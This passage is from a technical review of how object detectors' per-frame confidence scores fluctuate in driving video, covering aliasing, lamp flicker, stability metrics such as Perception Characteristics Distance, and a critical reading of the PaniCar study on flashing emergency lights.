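A detector might label a van "car" at 0.9 in two frames, "truck" at 0.8 in the third, and "car" at 0.9 in the fourth. A trace that follows only the class "car" has a blank in the third frame, so its average is 0.90 if the blank is skipped and 0.675 if it counts as zero. A trace that takes the highest-scoring class at that place has no blank and averages 0.875. Qian and colleagues show actual cases in which an object's category is inconsistent between consecutive frames.

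The best-class trace is better for checking whether the software detected an obstacle, because a car has to brake for a van however the detector classifies it. If a later step treats trucks and cars differently, the single-class trace matters too. Many detectors report only the highest-scoring class for each box, so the "car" score disappears once the "truck" score exceeds it. Storing the scores of all classes avoids this problem. Class labels also affect linking, because a tracker that only matches boxes of the same class will split the van into separate tracks when its label changes.

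### How often to sample

Running a detector on only one frame per second is faster than running it on every frame, but it can badly distort the trace. Feldman and colleagues found that scores from their recordings of emergency lights oscillated at about 1.3 Hz (cycles per second). At 24 frames per second, each cycle covers about 18 frames and is easy to see. At one frame per second, the oscillation advances 1.3 cycles between samples. A whole cycle returns the score to where it started, so the samples look the same as those from an oscillation of 0.3 cycles per second. The trace then shows a slow dip every 3.3 seconds that is not in the full-rate scores.

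This effect is called aliasing. If f is the real frequency and s is the number of samples per second, the apparent frequency is

f_apparent = |f − k × s|

where k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. A trace can only show a frequency correctly if it is below half the sampling rate. The tracking in *TOC-Bench* ran at 3 frames a second, which would put the limit at 1.5 Hz. An oscillation of 1.3 Hz would just fit, but with only 2.3 samples per cycle the trace would often miss the lowest point of a dip.

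Sparse sampling, such as one frame per second over several minutes, can still give a fair estimate of the average score, but it cannot measure gaps of a few frames. The estimate of the average also requires that the samples do not all fall at the same point in the oscillation.

### Lamps that pulse faster than the camera records

Aliasing can also happen in the camera, before the detector runs. Lamps on mains electricity flicker at twice the mains frequency, which is 100 Hz in Europe and 120 Hz in the United States (*Electric Network Frequency Optical Sensing Devices*, 2023). People don't notice the flicker, but a camera with a short exposure captures only part of a cycle in each frame.

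At 30 frames a second, a 100 Hz lamp goes through three and a third cycles between frames. Each frame therefore catches the lamp a third of a cycle later than the one before, and the brightness pattern repeats every three frames, or ten times a second. The formula gives the same answer, |100 − 3 × 30| = 10 Hz. Many cameras described as recording 30 frames a second actually record 29.97, and *Detecting the Presence of ENF Signal in Digital Videos* (2019) calculates 10.09 Hz for that rate. Small differences in frame rate can matter:

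| Frames per second | 100 Hz lamp appears at | 120 Hz lamp appears at |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 Hz | steady |
| 25 | steady | 5 Hz |
| 29.97 | 10.09 Hz | 0.12 Hz |
| 30 | 10 Hz | steady |
| 36 | 8 Hz | 12 Hz |

LED lamps flicker less predictably. Car headlamps, traffic lights and electronic speed signs often control brightness by switching their LEDs on and off rapidly. Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues (2021) say in *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* that the main restriction on the switching frequency is that it must be above 90 Hz, and that engineers are otherwise free to choose it. Filmed at 30 frames a second, an LED pulsing at 180 Hz looks steady, while one at 180.5 Hz appears to flash once every two seconds.

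The exposure time determines how strong the effect is. According to Wittpahl and colleagues, an exposure of 11 milliseconds is long enough to catch at least one pulse of any lamp above 90 Hz. For mains lamps, the exposure should last a whole number of brightness cycles, such as 10 milliseconds for a 100 Hz lamp, so that every frame collects the same amount of light. *BurstDeflicker* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for training software to remove flicker, includes scenes photographed at 1/1,000 to 1/2,000 of a second to capture flicker and at 1/50 or 1/60 of a second to suppress it. The longer exposures blur anything that moves, which is a drawback for a camera on a car.

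Most cheap cameras also read the image one row at a time, so the lamp's brightness changes while the camera records a frame, leaving dark bands across the picture. If the bands move between frames, a car can be in a bright part of one frame and a dark part of the next. Qu and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that this flicker impairs detection and tracking. Its effect on a confidence score probably depends on how much of the light on the car comes from the lamp, and may be negligible in daylight.

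Recording the scene again at a different frame rate is a good way to test whether a suspicious oscillation is real. A real 1.3 Hz oscillation stays at 1.3 Hz, but the false flicker from a 100 Hz lamp moves from 10 Hz at 30 frames a second to 4 Hz at 24. Dropping frames from the existing video is a poor substitute, because those frames already contain the aliased brightness.

### What to report

Another researcher should be able to reproduce a trace from the same video. That requires the following details:

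- The detector's exact version and weights, and its training data. "YOLO" is not enough, since Feldman and colleagues used YOLOv9 in some experiments and YOLOv3 in others.
- The input size and the method of resizing.
- Every threshold, including the lowest score kept and the overlap limit for removing duplicates. Geng and colleagues kept boxes scoring at least 0.5 on one dataset but 0.1 on two others, because the objects differed in size.
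- The rule for linking boxes to the object, with its minimum overlap, and the treatment of missing frames and class changes.
- The camera's frame rate and, if different, the number of frames per second given to the detector.
- The camera settings, above all exposure time, ISO (sensitivity to light), resolution, compression and any high-dynamic-range mode, which combines several exposures into one image.

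The frame rate is easy to leave out, but Wyton and Rehman (2026) show in *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* that omitting it can mislead readers. They tested a forensic method that estimates the local mains frequency from lamp flicker in a video. In one analysis of 346 clips, every clip recorded at 23.98, 24, 29.97 or 30 frames a second gave 60 Hz, and every clip at 25 or 50 gave 50 Hz. Because the frame rate had determined the estimate, they recommend reporting the rate with any such estimate, or withholding the estimate at these rates.

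Vassilev and colleagues name their camera model and publish their code, which settles many of these points. Publishing the raw boxes along with the finished trace also helps, because anyone who doubts the linking rule can then try another one without running the detector again. With 300 boxes per frame, a one-minute clip at 30 frames a second produces 540,000 rows, or a few tens of megabytes of text.

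## Measures that summarise a trace

A trace can contain thousands of scores, too many to compare by eye across detectors and drives. Any single summary number will reveal some failures and miss others. For example, an average can reveal a detector that gives a car low scores throughout, but not one that fails to detect the car for a second.

### Two traces with the same scores

Suppose a vehicle filming at 10 frames a second drives at 48 km/h towards a parked car, which stays in view for twelve frames. The detection threshold is 0.5. The two invented traces below contain the same twelve scores, but the low scores are scattered in one and mostly grouped together in the other.

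| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Grouped | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the formulas below, s_t is the score in frame t and T is the number of frames. The value d_t is 1 if s_t reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. L is the number of frames in the longest gap, r is the frame rate and v is the vehicle's speed.

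| Measure | Formula | Scattered | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_T) / T | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | lowest s_t | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Range | highest s_t − lowest s_t | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of frames above the threshold | (d_1 + … + d_T) / T | 67% | 67% |
| Threshold crossings | number of frames where d_t differs from d_(t−1) | 7 | 3 |
| Longest gap in seconds | L / r | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
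| Longest gap in metres | v × L / r | 1.3 m | 4.0 m |
| First stable detection | first t where d_t, d_(t+1) and d_(t+2) are all 1 | never | frame 2 |

The first four measures ignore the order of the frames, so they are identical for the two traces. A low mean suggests that the object is hard to detect throughout the clip, such as a dark car far away. The minimum reflects even a single bad frame, but it tends to be lower in longer clips because each extra frame is another chance of a low score. The score that 5% of frames fall below is a fairer way to compare clips of different lengths. The range shows large swings, but it also grows when a car simply comes closer and its score rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The share of frames above the threshold is the recall for this one car.

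The scattered trace has more threshold crossings, which reveal flicker, but the grouped trace has the longest gap. If a vehicle's tracker fills gaps of up to two frames, the grouped trace is more worrying because its gap lasts three. The table counts only the missed frames, but 0.4 seconds pass and the vehicle travels 5.3 m between the last detection before the gap (frame 4) and the next one (frame 8).

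The number of crossings and the longest gap both depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.3 instead of 0.5, each trace has one missed frame and two crossings, so neither measure distinguishes the traces. Anyone reporting a longest gap should therefore give it at several thresholds, or at the one the vehicle uses.

First stable detection shows when a detector picks up an object late. Requiring several good frames in a row stops one lucky frame from counting, but the number required is arbitrary. If it is three, the grouped trace qualifies at frame 2, although software running live could not know this until frame 4. If the parked car was 60 m away in frame 1, it is 56 m away by frame 4. If only two good frames are required, the scattered trace also qualifies at frame 2. A stable detection does not guarantee good detection in later frames. The grouped trace's longest gap comes immediately after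 its first stable detection.

### Changes from one frame to the next

A measure of frame-to-frame change needs no detection threshold. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, include one in their Stability Index, which grades detectors that place boxes in three-dimensional space. For an object's scores c_1 and c_2 in consecutive frames, the confidence part of the index is

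1 − |c_1 − c_2| / (c_99 − c_01)

with negative results set to zero. The divisor is the spread between the 99th and 1st percentiles of all the detector's scores. If that spread is 0.90, the average over the eleven pairs of frames is 0.70 for the scattered trace and 0.86 for the grouped one. The trace with the longer gap therefore looks steadier, because its score drops once and stays down.

Without the divisor, halving every score would make a detector look more stable even if its behaviour stayed the same. The correction makes sense if engineers choose a new threshold for each detector. With a fixed threshold, the index has the same weakness as AP, because neither changes when every score is halved.

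The full index multiplies the confidence part by the average stability of the box's position, size and heading. On the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of driving recordings, Wang and colleagues found no evident correlation between the index and mAP. They also trained the CenterPoint detector to make consistent errors on the same object across nearby frames, which raised its vehicle index from 80.5 to 86.0 out of 100.

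### Periodic disturbances

The Fourier transform breaks a trace into waves of different frequencies and measures the strength of each. Subtract the mean m from every score, then compute

A_k = (2 / T) × |sum over t of (s_t − m) × e^(−2πi × k × t / T)|

for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, stopping below T/2. A_k is the amplitude of the wave that completes k cycles during the clip, and its frequency is k × r / T.

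The scattered trace has a low score every third frame, or four cycles in twelve frames, which is 3.3 Hz. The amplitude at that frequency is 0.28 in the scattered trace and 0.06 in the grouped one. That frequency accounts for 82% of the variance of the scattered trace and 4% of the variance of the grouped one. The transform therefore separates two traces that have the same mean and variance, and it gives a frequency to compare with anything in the scene that flashes or pulses. It detects long gaps poorly, because a single drop spreads its energy over many frequencies and produces no sharp peak.

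Neighbouring frequencies are r / T apart, which is one divided by the length of the clip in seconds. For these 1.2-second traces the spacing is 0.83 Hz, too coarse to give the precise frequency of an oscillation such as the 1.3 Hz one that Feldman and colleagues found under emergency lights. Ten seconds of video would reduce the spacing to 0.1 Hz. The score of an approaching car also climbs over the clip, which adds power at the lowest frequencies unless the analyst subtracts the trend first. Filling blanks with zeros creates sharp edges, which can dominate the spectrum of a clip with many blanks.

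### Fragments and jittering boxes

Researchers on video detection have built similar measures for whole test sets. The fragment error of Zhang and Wang is the number of crossings divided by the largest possible number, averaged over N objects:

E_F = (1 / N) × sum over objects of f_k / (t_k − 1)

Here f_k counts how often object k changes between detected and missed, and t_k is the number of frames in which it appears. The scattered trace gets 7/11 = 0.64 and the grouped trace 3/11 = 0.27. A car that the detector misses in all twelve frames gets a perfect 0, so fragment error means little without recall. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tests traffic-sign recognition on in-vehicle hardware and measures label flicker by checking how consistently the system labels each tracked sign. It warns that this measure has the same weakness, since a system that gives the same wrong label every time would score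 100%.

Zhang and Wang also measure jitter in the box, which a confidence trace does not record. For each frame, they divide the horizontal error of the box's centre by the width of the labelled box, and the vertical error by its height. They then take the standard deviation of each value along the object's path, add the two, and average the sums over objects to get the centre position error. On a car 100 pixels wide, a box that alternates between 5 pixels too far left and 5 pixels too far right has an error of 0.05, while a box that always sits 10 pixels too far right has an error of 0, even though it is further off in every frame. A third term measures jitter in the box's size and shape in the same way.

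Jitter measures exclude constant offsets by design, since accuracy metrics already cover them. Jitter matters because some warning systems estimate the time to a collision from how fast the box grows. If a vehicle closes at 10 m/s on a car 60 m away whose box is 50 pixels wide, the box grows by about 0.3 pixels per frame at 30 frames a second, so a one-pixel wobble is more than three times as large as the real growth.

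Zhang and Wang ran two detectors, each with eight combinations of post-processing, on 16 street and driving clips. Accuracy correlated relatively weakly with all three kinds of instability. Copying confident detections into neighbouring frames helped mainly with fragments, and smoothing boxes with a tracker helped mainly with jitter. Measuring any of the three kinds of instability requires labels that follow each object through the video, which Zhang and Wang call a limitation of their work.

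### Average delay

Mao and colleagues measure how many frames pass between an object's appearance and its first detection. A detector could cut this delay to zero by reporting boxes everywhere, so a fair comparison has to limit false alarms. *CaTDet* (2018) did this by comparing detectors' delays at the same precision. Mao and colleagues point out that the measured delay can then fall even if the scores in earlier frames stay the same. In their example, a detector raises its score for an object only in the fourth frame. This improves precision, so the threshold can drop from 0.75 to 0.35 to restore the original precision, and the measured delay falls from two frames to zero. They instead limit the ratio of false positives to labelled objects, which extra correct detections cannot change.

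Their formula starts from the assumption that a detector finds an object with the same probability p in every frame. The expected delay is then 1/p − 1, or four frames if p is 0.2. They measure the mean delay D_j at six false-positive ratios from 0.1 to 3.2, convert each delay back to a probability, and average the probabilities:

average delay = 1 / (average of 1 / (D_j + 1)) − 1

With only two ratios and mean delays of 4 and 14 frames, the probabilities are 1/5 and 1/15, and the average delay is 6.5 frames. An ordinary average would give 9. The formula gives more weight to short delays because cutting a delay from one frame to none matters more than cutting it from 15 to 14.

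Any delay over 30 frames counts as 30. This stops a few very long delays from dominating the result, but on a road those may be the cases of most interest. One detector, R-FCN, took more than 100 frames to find 10.2% of the objects, about twice the 5.3% that a constant detection probability would predict. The worst examples were blurred, heavily occluded or very low in resolution. At 30 frames a second and 48 km/h, a vehicle travels 13 m in 30 frames and 44 m in 100, but the formula scores both delays the same.

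Reducing flicker can also lengthen the delay. Mao and colleagues tested a method that combines image features from several frames before scoring an object. It raised mAP from 0.642 to 0.675 but lengthened the average delay from 9.0 to 10.2 frames. To find out why, they plotted the confidence trace of one object. The frame-by-frame detector's score swung widely, while the combined method's score climbed slowly and reached the threshold later. In another test, adding a set of small anchors to Faster R-CNN cut the delay for small objects from 13.5 to 11.3 frames and barely changed mAP (0.563 to 0.562).

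### Continuity without labels

Chen and colleagues wanted measures for robots working where nobody has labelled anything. Their method runs a tracker on the detector's output and looks for faults in the resulting tracks, on the assumption that real objects move smoothly and don't blink in and out of existence. They combine four continuity errors:

- tracks shorter than 3 frames, as a share of the video's length
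- tracks shorter than 10 frames, as a share of the video's length
- missed frames inside tracks, divided by the total length of all tracks
- the share of tracks with at least one missed frame

The combined error is the sum of the four errors, each put on a logarithmic scale because the raw values are small. The jitter measure applies the Fourier transform to the position and size of the boxes instead of the score, and gives more weight to higher frequencies.

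If the tracker tolerates three missed frames, each twelve-frame trace becomes one track containing three misses. The continuity errors are then identical, so this method would not distinguish the scattered misses from the grouped ones.

An object that the detector never finds produces no track and therefore no error, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In their results, RetinaNet had a higher mAP than SSD (0.656 versus 0.630) but a worse continuity error (0.943 versus 0.862). They explain that RetinaNet detects difficult objects intermittently, while SSD is likely to miss them altogether. A detector can therefore have a lower continuity error because it misses difficult objects completely.

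Post-processing can reduce continuity error even further. Chen and colleagues filled gaps with predicted boxes and withheld each object until it had a track of about ten frames, which reduced SSD's continuity error from 0.862 to 0.029. The missed-frame errors fell to zero because the software had filled every gap. But at 30 frames a second, withholding new objects for ten frames delays every first detection by a third of a second, during which a car at 48 km/h travels 4.4 m.

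### Perception Characteristics Distance

Most of these measures count frames or seconds. Jiang and colleagues ask instead how far away a detector can still be relied on, and call their answer the Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD). They calculate it in four steps:

1. For each frame, multiply the confidence score by the box's IoU with the label and call the product y. Plot y against the distance x to the object.
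2. Fit a smooth curve through the points to estimate the mean of y at each distance, μ(x). The curve is a spline, made of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly, with a penalty for sharp bends.
3. Look for distances where the scatter around the curve changes. A statistical test compares a single variance for all the points with separate variances on either side of a candidate distance. If the split fits significantly better, repeat the test on each side.
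4. Treat y at each distance as a normal distribution, with its mean from the curve and its standard deviation σ from the surrounding segment.

The user then chooses a quality threshold y_min and a probability p_min. PCD is the farthest distance at which the chance of y exceeding y_min is greater than p_min:

PCD = largest x for which Φ((μ(x) − y_min) / σ(x)) > p_min

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose two detectors both have a mean of 0.6 at 80 m, and y_min is 0.5. The first has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its mean is one standard deviation above the threshold, and its chance of exceeding the threshold is Φ(1) = 84%. The second has a standard deviation of 0.3, so its chance is Φ(0.33) = 63%. If p_min is 0.8, only the first detector passes at 80 m.

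PCD is attractive because it penalises fluctuation, but it does so only when p_min is above 0.5. At 0.5, the condition holds whenever the mean is above y_min, whatever the standard deviation. Jiang and colleagues illustrate their method with both thresholds at 0.5, and report a PCD of 94.8 m in clear daylight and 71.4 m in rain for the detector Grounding DINO. Those figures therefore compare two mean curves, with no penalty for fluctuation.

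When the mean confidence is below 0.5, fluctuation raises the chance of exceeding 0.5 instead of lowering it. If the mean is 0.4, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a 16% chance, and a standard deviation of 0.3 gives 37%. At a p_min of 0.3, only the detector with the larger standard deviation would pass. Jiang and colleagues also average PCD over many pairs of thresholds, and the range they show is 0.1 to 0.9 for both thresholds. About half of those settings reward fluctuation instead of penalising it.

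### The SensorRainFall test

To test PCD, Jiang and colleagues recorded the SensorRainFall dataset on a test road in Virginia where towers can produce rain. It has 1,231 frames with a red car and a dummy pedestrian as targets, at distances from about 4 to 250 m. The frames cover clear daylight, rainy daylight, rainy night, and rainy night under streetlights. Because there is no clear night, the effect of darkness cannot be separated from that of rain at night. The strength of the rain is also uncertain, because the paper gives 64 mm per hour in one place and 20 and 40 mm per hour in another.

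Five object detectors and five segmentation models, which outline an object's exact shape, processed the frames without any extra training. For the car, the detectors had the following average PCD in metres, with COCO-style AP in brackets:

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 (0.511) | 57.2 (0.367) | 3.8 (0.056) | 4.8 (0.049) |
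| Grounding DINO | 92.7 (0.553) | 86.6 (0.484) | 29.6 (0.125) | 34.3 (0.235) |
| DyHead | 71.0 (0.533) | 66.0 (0.468) | 21.5 (0.144) | 37.1 (0.226) |
| YOLOX | 73.1 (0.401) | 52.4 (0.323) | 23.8 (0.106) | 32.2 (0.187) |
| GLIP | 60.2 (0.421) | 42.6 (0.288) | 37.3 (0.133) | 34.3 (0.150) |

In rainy daylight, PCD and AP rank the five detectors identically. In clear daylight, Deformable DETR comes first by PCD and third by AP, though it also comes first by AP when AP uses only the customary IoU minimum of 0.5. YOLOX scores slightly higher than DyHead by PCD despite a much lower AP. The two measures disagree most clearly on the rainy night, when DyHead has the highest AP but only the fourth-highest PCD, and GLIP has the highest PCD.

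Some of these differences may come from the scale of the scores. PCD applies fixed thresholds to a product that includes the score, so a detector with lower scores gets a shorter distance than another that ranks its boxes equally well. Calibration therefore matters when comparing PCD between detectors.

The pedestrian was much harder to detect than the car. In clear daylight, the detectors' average PCD for the pedestrian ranged from 13.5 to 27.4 m, and the best result in any condition was 34.5 m, for GLIP in rainy daylight. Among the segmentation models, Mask2Former reached 107 m for the car in both clear and rainy daylight but only 22 m on the rainy night. All five segmentation models had an average PCD of zero for the pedestrian on the rainy night.

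Those five failures also undermine Jiang and colleagues' interpretation of the larger number of change points in rain as a sign of reduced stability. The analysis found no change points for the five models that failed on the pedestrian. A change point marks where the scatter grows or shrinks, so a detector that is equally erratic at every distance, or that never finds the object, has none.

### How far to trust the distance

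The normal distribution is a poor fit for a quantity that cannot go below 0 or above 1. With a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, it assigns a 31% probability to values above 1. The error can change the conclusion for distant objects, which a detector often either finds or misses completely. Suppose y is 0.7 in 70% of frames and 0 in the rest. The mean is 0.49 and the standard deviation 0.32, so the formula gives a 49% chance of exceeding 0.5, when the true figure is 70%. Counting the share of successful frames in each 10 m stretch would avoid assuming a normal distribution, but each estimate would be based on fewer frames.

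The method also treats frames as independent. In clear daylight the car appears in 278 images over about 209 m, or one every 0.75 m, so neighbouring images are bound to look alike. If the correlation between errors in consecutive frames were 0.8 and shrank by the same factor with each further frame, 278 frames would give about as precise a mean as 31 independent ones. Brief spray on the lens could then look like a real change in the detector's reliability at that distance. Repeating the drive several times and computing PCD separately for each run would show how much the result varies by chance.

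A more serious problem is that the formula takes the largest distance that passes, even if the detector fails at nearer ones. Suppose the mean stays at 0.6 between 60 and 90 m, while the standard deviation is 0.3 from 60 to 75 m and 0.1 from 75 to 90 m. With y_min at 0.5 and p_min at 0.8, the detector fails at 70 m and passes at 90 m. If it fails everywhere beyond that, its PCD is 90 m, although it is unreliable for 15 m of the approach. Jiang and colleagues describe PCD as the distance within which detections are consistently reliable. That description would require a stricter definition, such as the largest x for which every smaller distance also passes. If the detector passes everywhere up to 60 m, the stricter definition gives a PCD of 60 m.

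The average PCD may also add less than its derivation suggests. If y falls steadily with distance and the frames are evenly spaced, averaging the PCD over all quality thresholds gives roughly the area under the mean curve, which is the mean of y times the length of the drive. In clear daylight, the farthest frame is at 214 m and Deformable DETR's mean y is 0.487, so this estimate is 104 m. The published average PCD is 104.9 m. The same estimate is within 2 m of the published figure for Grounding DINO, DyHead and YOLOX, and within about 5 m for GLIP. One advantage of PCD over the plain mean is that extra frames from beyond the detector's range should barely affect it, whereas they lower the mean. For a braking system, a single PCD that uses the stricter definition and a high p_min, such as 0.9, would be more useful than the average.

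## Flashing emergency lights: a failure found in the trace

Between 2018 and 2021, Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system ran into about 16 stationary emergency vehicles. Security researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu wondered whether the vehicles' flashing lights could stop an object detector from finding a parked car. They first circulated their results in late 2024 as EpileptiCar. That version used five dashcams and no Teslas, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds*. In May 2025, Feldman and colleagues released a fuller version, *PaniCar*, which added a Tesla's camera and a different fix. Most of the evidence in *PaniCar* comes from confidence traces.

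### The same car with its lights off and on

The main recording was a 30-second video from the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, showing a car with its emergency lights first off and then on. The researchers ran YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on the frames and plotted each detector's confidence score for the car. Once the lights came on, scores that had been above 0.9 swung widely and at times fell below 0.4. All four detectors' scores swung, though by different amounts.

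They then repeated the test with seven driver-assistance cameras and a phone. The seven were the Tesla's camera, one from a company they call "manufacturer C", and five dashcams sold on Amazon. Each camera filmed a car with blue emergency lights for a minute, with the lights off for the first half and on for the second. SSD's scores fell below 0.4 while the lights were on. Most of the recordings gave a steadier trace while the lights were off.

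The test used only video from the dashcams, not their collision warnings, and ran the same four public detectors on it. It therefore shows that the effect doesn't depend on one lens or image processor, but not how seven commercial warning systems would behave. The design is still good for comparing scores, because the first half of each recording is a baseline from the same camera, showing the same car less than a minute earlier.

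### Following the flashes from lamp to score

To find the cause, the researchers first compared two frames from a Tesla recording. SSD gave the car a score of 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. The red, green and blue values of the car's pixels had clearly different distributions in the two frames, and the researchers concluded that flare from the lights changes the car's colours, which changes the score.

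Two frames are weak evidence that the colour shift causes the drop in confidence. A flash also changes brightness and contrast and can hide the edges of the car, so the drop might have another cause. In a later test using a phone and Faster R-CNN, blue, yellow and red lamps all made the scores vary much more than they did with the lamps off. If hue were the main problem, the lamp's colour would probably matter more.

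The evidence on timing is much better. The researchers recorded another minute of video with an AZDOME dashcam and computed separate spectra for the lights-off and lights-on halves of each detector's trace. All four detectors' spectra had a peak at about 1.3 Hz with the lights on, and none had it with the lights off. In a laboratory, they then pointed a photodiode, a sensor that turns light into a voltage, at the lamp. The photodiode's signal also had a peak at about 1.3 Hz, only while the lamp was on.

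A photodiode has no frame rate, video compression or automatic exposure, any of which might have put a false rhythm into the dashcam footage. Its reading therefore shows that the 1.3 Hz rhythm comes from the lamp. The lamp completes about 39 cycles in 30 seconds, and the spectrum can separate frequencies about 0.03 Hz apart, so a chance match in all four detectors is very unlikely. Faster R-CNN's trace also had the peak when the researchers filmed four other cars (white, silver, yellow and red).

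The case would have been even stronger if the researchers had changed the lamp's flash rate and checked that the peak moved with it. They had lamps with 14 different patterns, but for those recordings they reported how often the score exceeded various thresholds, not the spectra.

A matching rhythm also doesn't show where the damage happens between the lamp and the score. Flare might cover the car, or the camera might shorten its exposure in response to the flash and leave the car too dark. Many cameras also build each frame from several exposures taken in quick succession, a method that assumes steady light, so flashing might spoil the merged image. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) showed that deliberately pulsed light can do this before any detector receives the image, including on a parked driver-assistance camera. The light came from an attack tool rather than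 an ordinary emergency lamp, so the paper demonstrates a related mechanism but does not replicate the PaniCar result.

### Fourteen light patterns

The 14 patterns came from two sets of roof lights, one all blue and the other red and blue, with seven patterns each. The researchers filmed each pattern for 30 seconds with the AZDOME dashcam. For each possible threshold, they calculated the share of frames in which the car's confidence score exceeded it.

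Faster R-CNN's performance dropped very little with the blue lights, and it still found the car in 90% of frames at a threshold of 0.9. With the red and blue lights, 20% of its scores were below 0.4. Each colour combination came from a different product, so the difference could be due to brightness or flash timing as much as colour.

The blue result also shows that a peak in the spectrum doesn't prove that detection failed. Faster R-CNN's trace had a clear 1.3 Hz peak under the same model of blue lamp that hardly affected its detections in the pattern test. A score that moved between 0.92 and 0.98 in time with a lamp would produce a peak, but software with an ordinary threshold would still detect the car. The peak identifies the source of a disturbance, but only the trace shows whether the score dips far enough to cause a missed detection.

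Feldman and colleagues point out that a lower detection threshold would recover many of the lost frames but, as usual, produce more false positives. Each carmaker decides how to balance the two and usually doesn't disclose its choice. A detector tuned to report doubtful objects might keep detecting the car throughout the flashing, but might also cause the vehicle using it to brake for a cardboard box.

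### Darkness, camera settings and distance

For most of the remaining tests, the researchers filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from five metres away with a Samsung phone, changing one condition at a time. The results below are for Faster R-CNN with the emergency lights on. The "range" spans the car's lowest to highest confidence scores in a recording.

| Condition | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient light | ten recordings, from daylight to darkness | wider range in the dark |
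| Shutter speed | ten settings, from 1/500 to 1/30 of a second | wider range at longer exposures |
| ISO | seven settings, from 300 to 3,200 | narrower range at higher ISO |
| Frame rate | 24, 30, 60 and 120 frames a second | no change in range |
| Viewing angle | five angles, from 90 to 270 degrees | highest scores at about 225 degrees |
| Distance | 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 m | highest average score at 10 m |

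The problem required both darkness and flashing, since scores stayed high at night when the emergency lights were off. The worst frame scored 0.59 in complete darkness, compared with 0.95 in the brightest recording. Software with a threshold of 0.5 would still have kept the car in every frame of that night recording, so the combination doesn't always produce a gap in detection.

The light readings look doubtful. The researchers give the brightest as 160,000 lux, which is more than direct midday sun. But they made the ten recordings 15 minutes apart and ended in darkness, and daylight does not fade that fast. The order from bright to dark is probably right even if the scale is wrong.

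The shutter and ISO results are hard to reconcile because a longer exposure made the scores less stable and a higher ISO made them more stable, though both brighten the picture. The phone may have adjusted one setting to compensate for the other. If it shortened the exposure whenever the researchers raised the ISO, both tests would have measured the same effect. Repeating the tests with both settings locked would show whether this happened.

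The frame-rate result fits a real 1.3 Hz disturbance, which even 24 frames a second is fast enough to follow. However, all of these comparisons use the range, which depends on only two frames in each recording. A 30-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 720 frames, and a single outlier could widen the range even if the other 719 stayed the same. The share of frames below a threshold would have been less sensitive to outliers.

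Faster R-CNN failed to detect the car in its worst frame at both 3 m and 30 m. At 3 m, the lamps saturated much of the picture, and at 30 m, their glare hid a car that filled only 0.9% of the frame. The tests went no farther than 30 m, which is too short for fast roads. A vehicle braking hard from 100 km/h, at 7 m/s², needs about 55 m to stop, excluding reaction time.

Emergency lights are easier to detect in the dark, even though their contrast with the surroundings makes the car itself harder to detect. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained on blue emergency lights. In static tests at night, it almost always found the lights up to 40 to 50 m away but lost them beyond 60 m because they became too small. In tests with a moving emergency vehicle, its detection rate was above 91% by day and above 99% at night. A vehicle could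 therefore use the flashing as a cue that something is parked ahead, though this would not give it an accurate box around the car.

### Three trackers and an ambiguous plot

Some driver-assistance systems put a tracker between the detector and the software that makes driving decisions, and it might keep following the car when the detector's confidence dips. To test this, the researchers ran three trackers (OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack) on Faster R-CNN's detections from an AZDOME recording. They plotted the scores again, saw the same behaviour with and without a tracker, and concluded that tracking does not make up for the lost detections.

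The plots can't show whether the trackers lost the car, because a tracked object's score still comes from the detector. A tracker can fill a gap with a predicted box, but that box has no new score. The plot would therefore have the same dip or blank whether the tracker had dropped the car or was still reporting it in the right place. The plots can show only that the trackers did not raise the detector's weak scores, which most trackers are not designed to do.

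A proper test would count the frames in which each tracker still listed the car, check the predicted position against a label, and record whether the car came back with a new identity. It would also report how many frames the detector missed the car in. This matters because the recording used blue lights, which caused Faster R-CNN little trouble in the pattern test.

The result would depend mostly on how long the tracker waits before deleting an object. At 1.3 Hz, one cycle takes 0.77 seconds. If the score stays below the threshold for half of each cycle, the gap lasts 0.38 seconds, or about 12 frames at 30 frames a second. With the two-frame limit in *Albireo*, a tracker would drop the car in every cycle. Its developers describe that limit as a short time budget to be adjusted for other kinds of motion. A tracker that waited half a second would keep tracking the car through the whole gap,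 and the car's position would be easy to predict because the car is parked and the camera is stationary. But on the road, it would also keep reporting cars for half a second after they had gone.

So the researchers may be right about trackers with little patience. Their experiment leaves the others untested.

### The proposed repair

The researchers first tried four existing methods for removing flare from images, but none helped Faster R-CNN. Its average score on videos of emergency vehicles was 0.63 without flare removal and between 0.44 and 0.59 with it. Three of the four methods were also too slow to keep up with a camera running at 30 frames a second, since they took at least 40 milliseconds per frame and a new frame arrives every 33.

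Their own repair, Caracetamol, processes each frame in four steps:

1. A small network called a denoiser removes the flare.
2. A retrained copy of the detector processes the cleaned frame.
3. The original detector processes the untouched frame.
4. A final step combines the two sets of detections.

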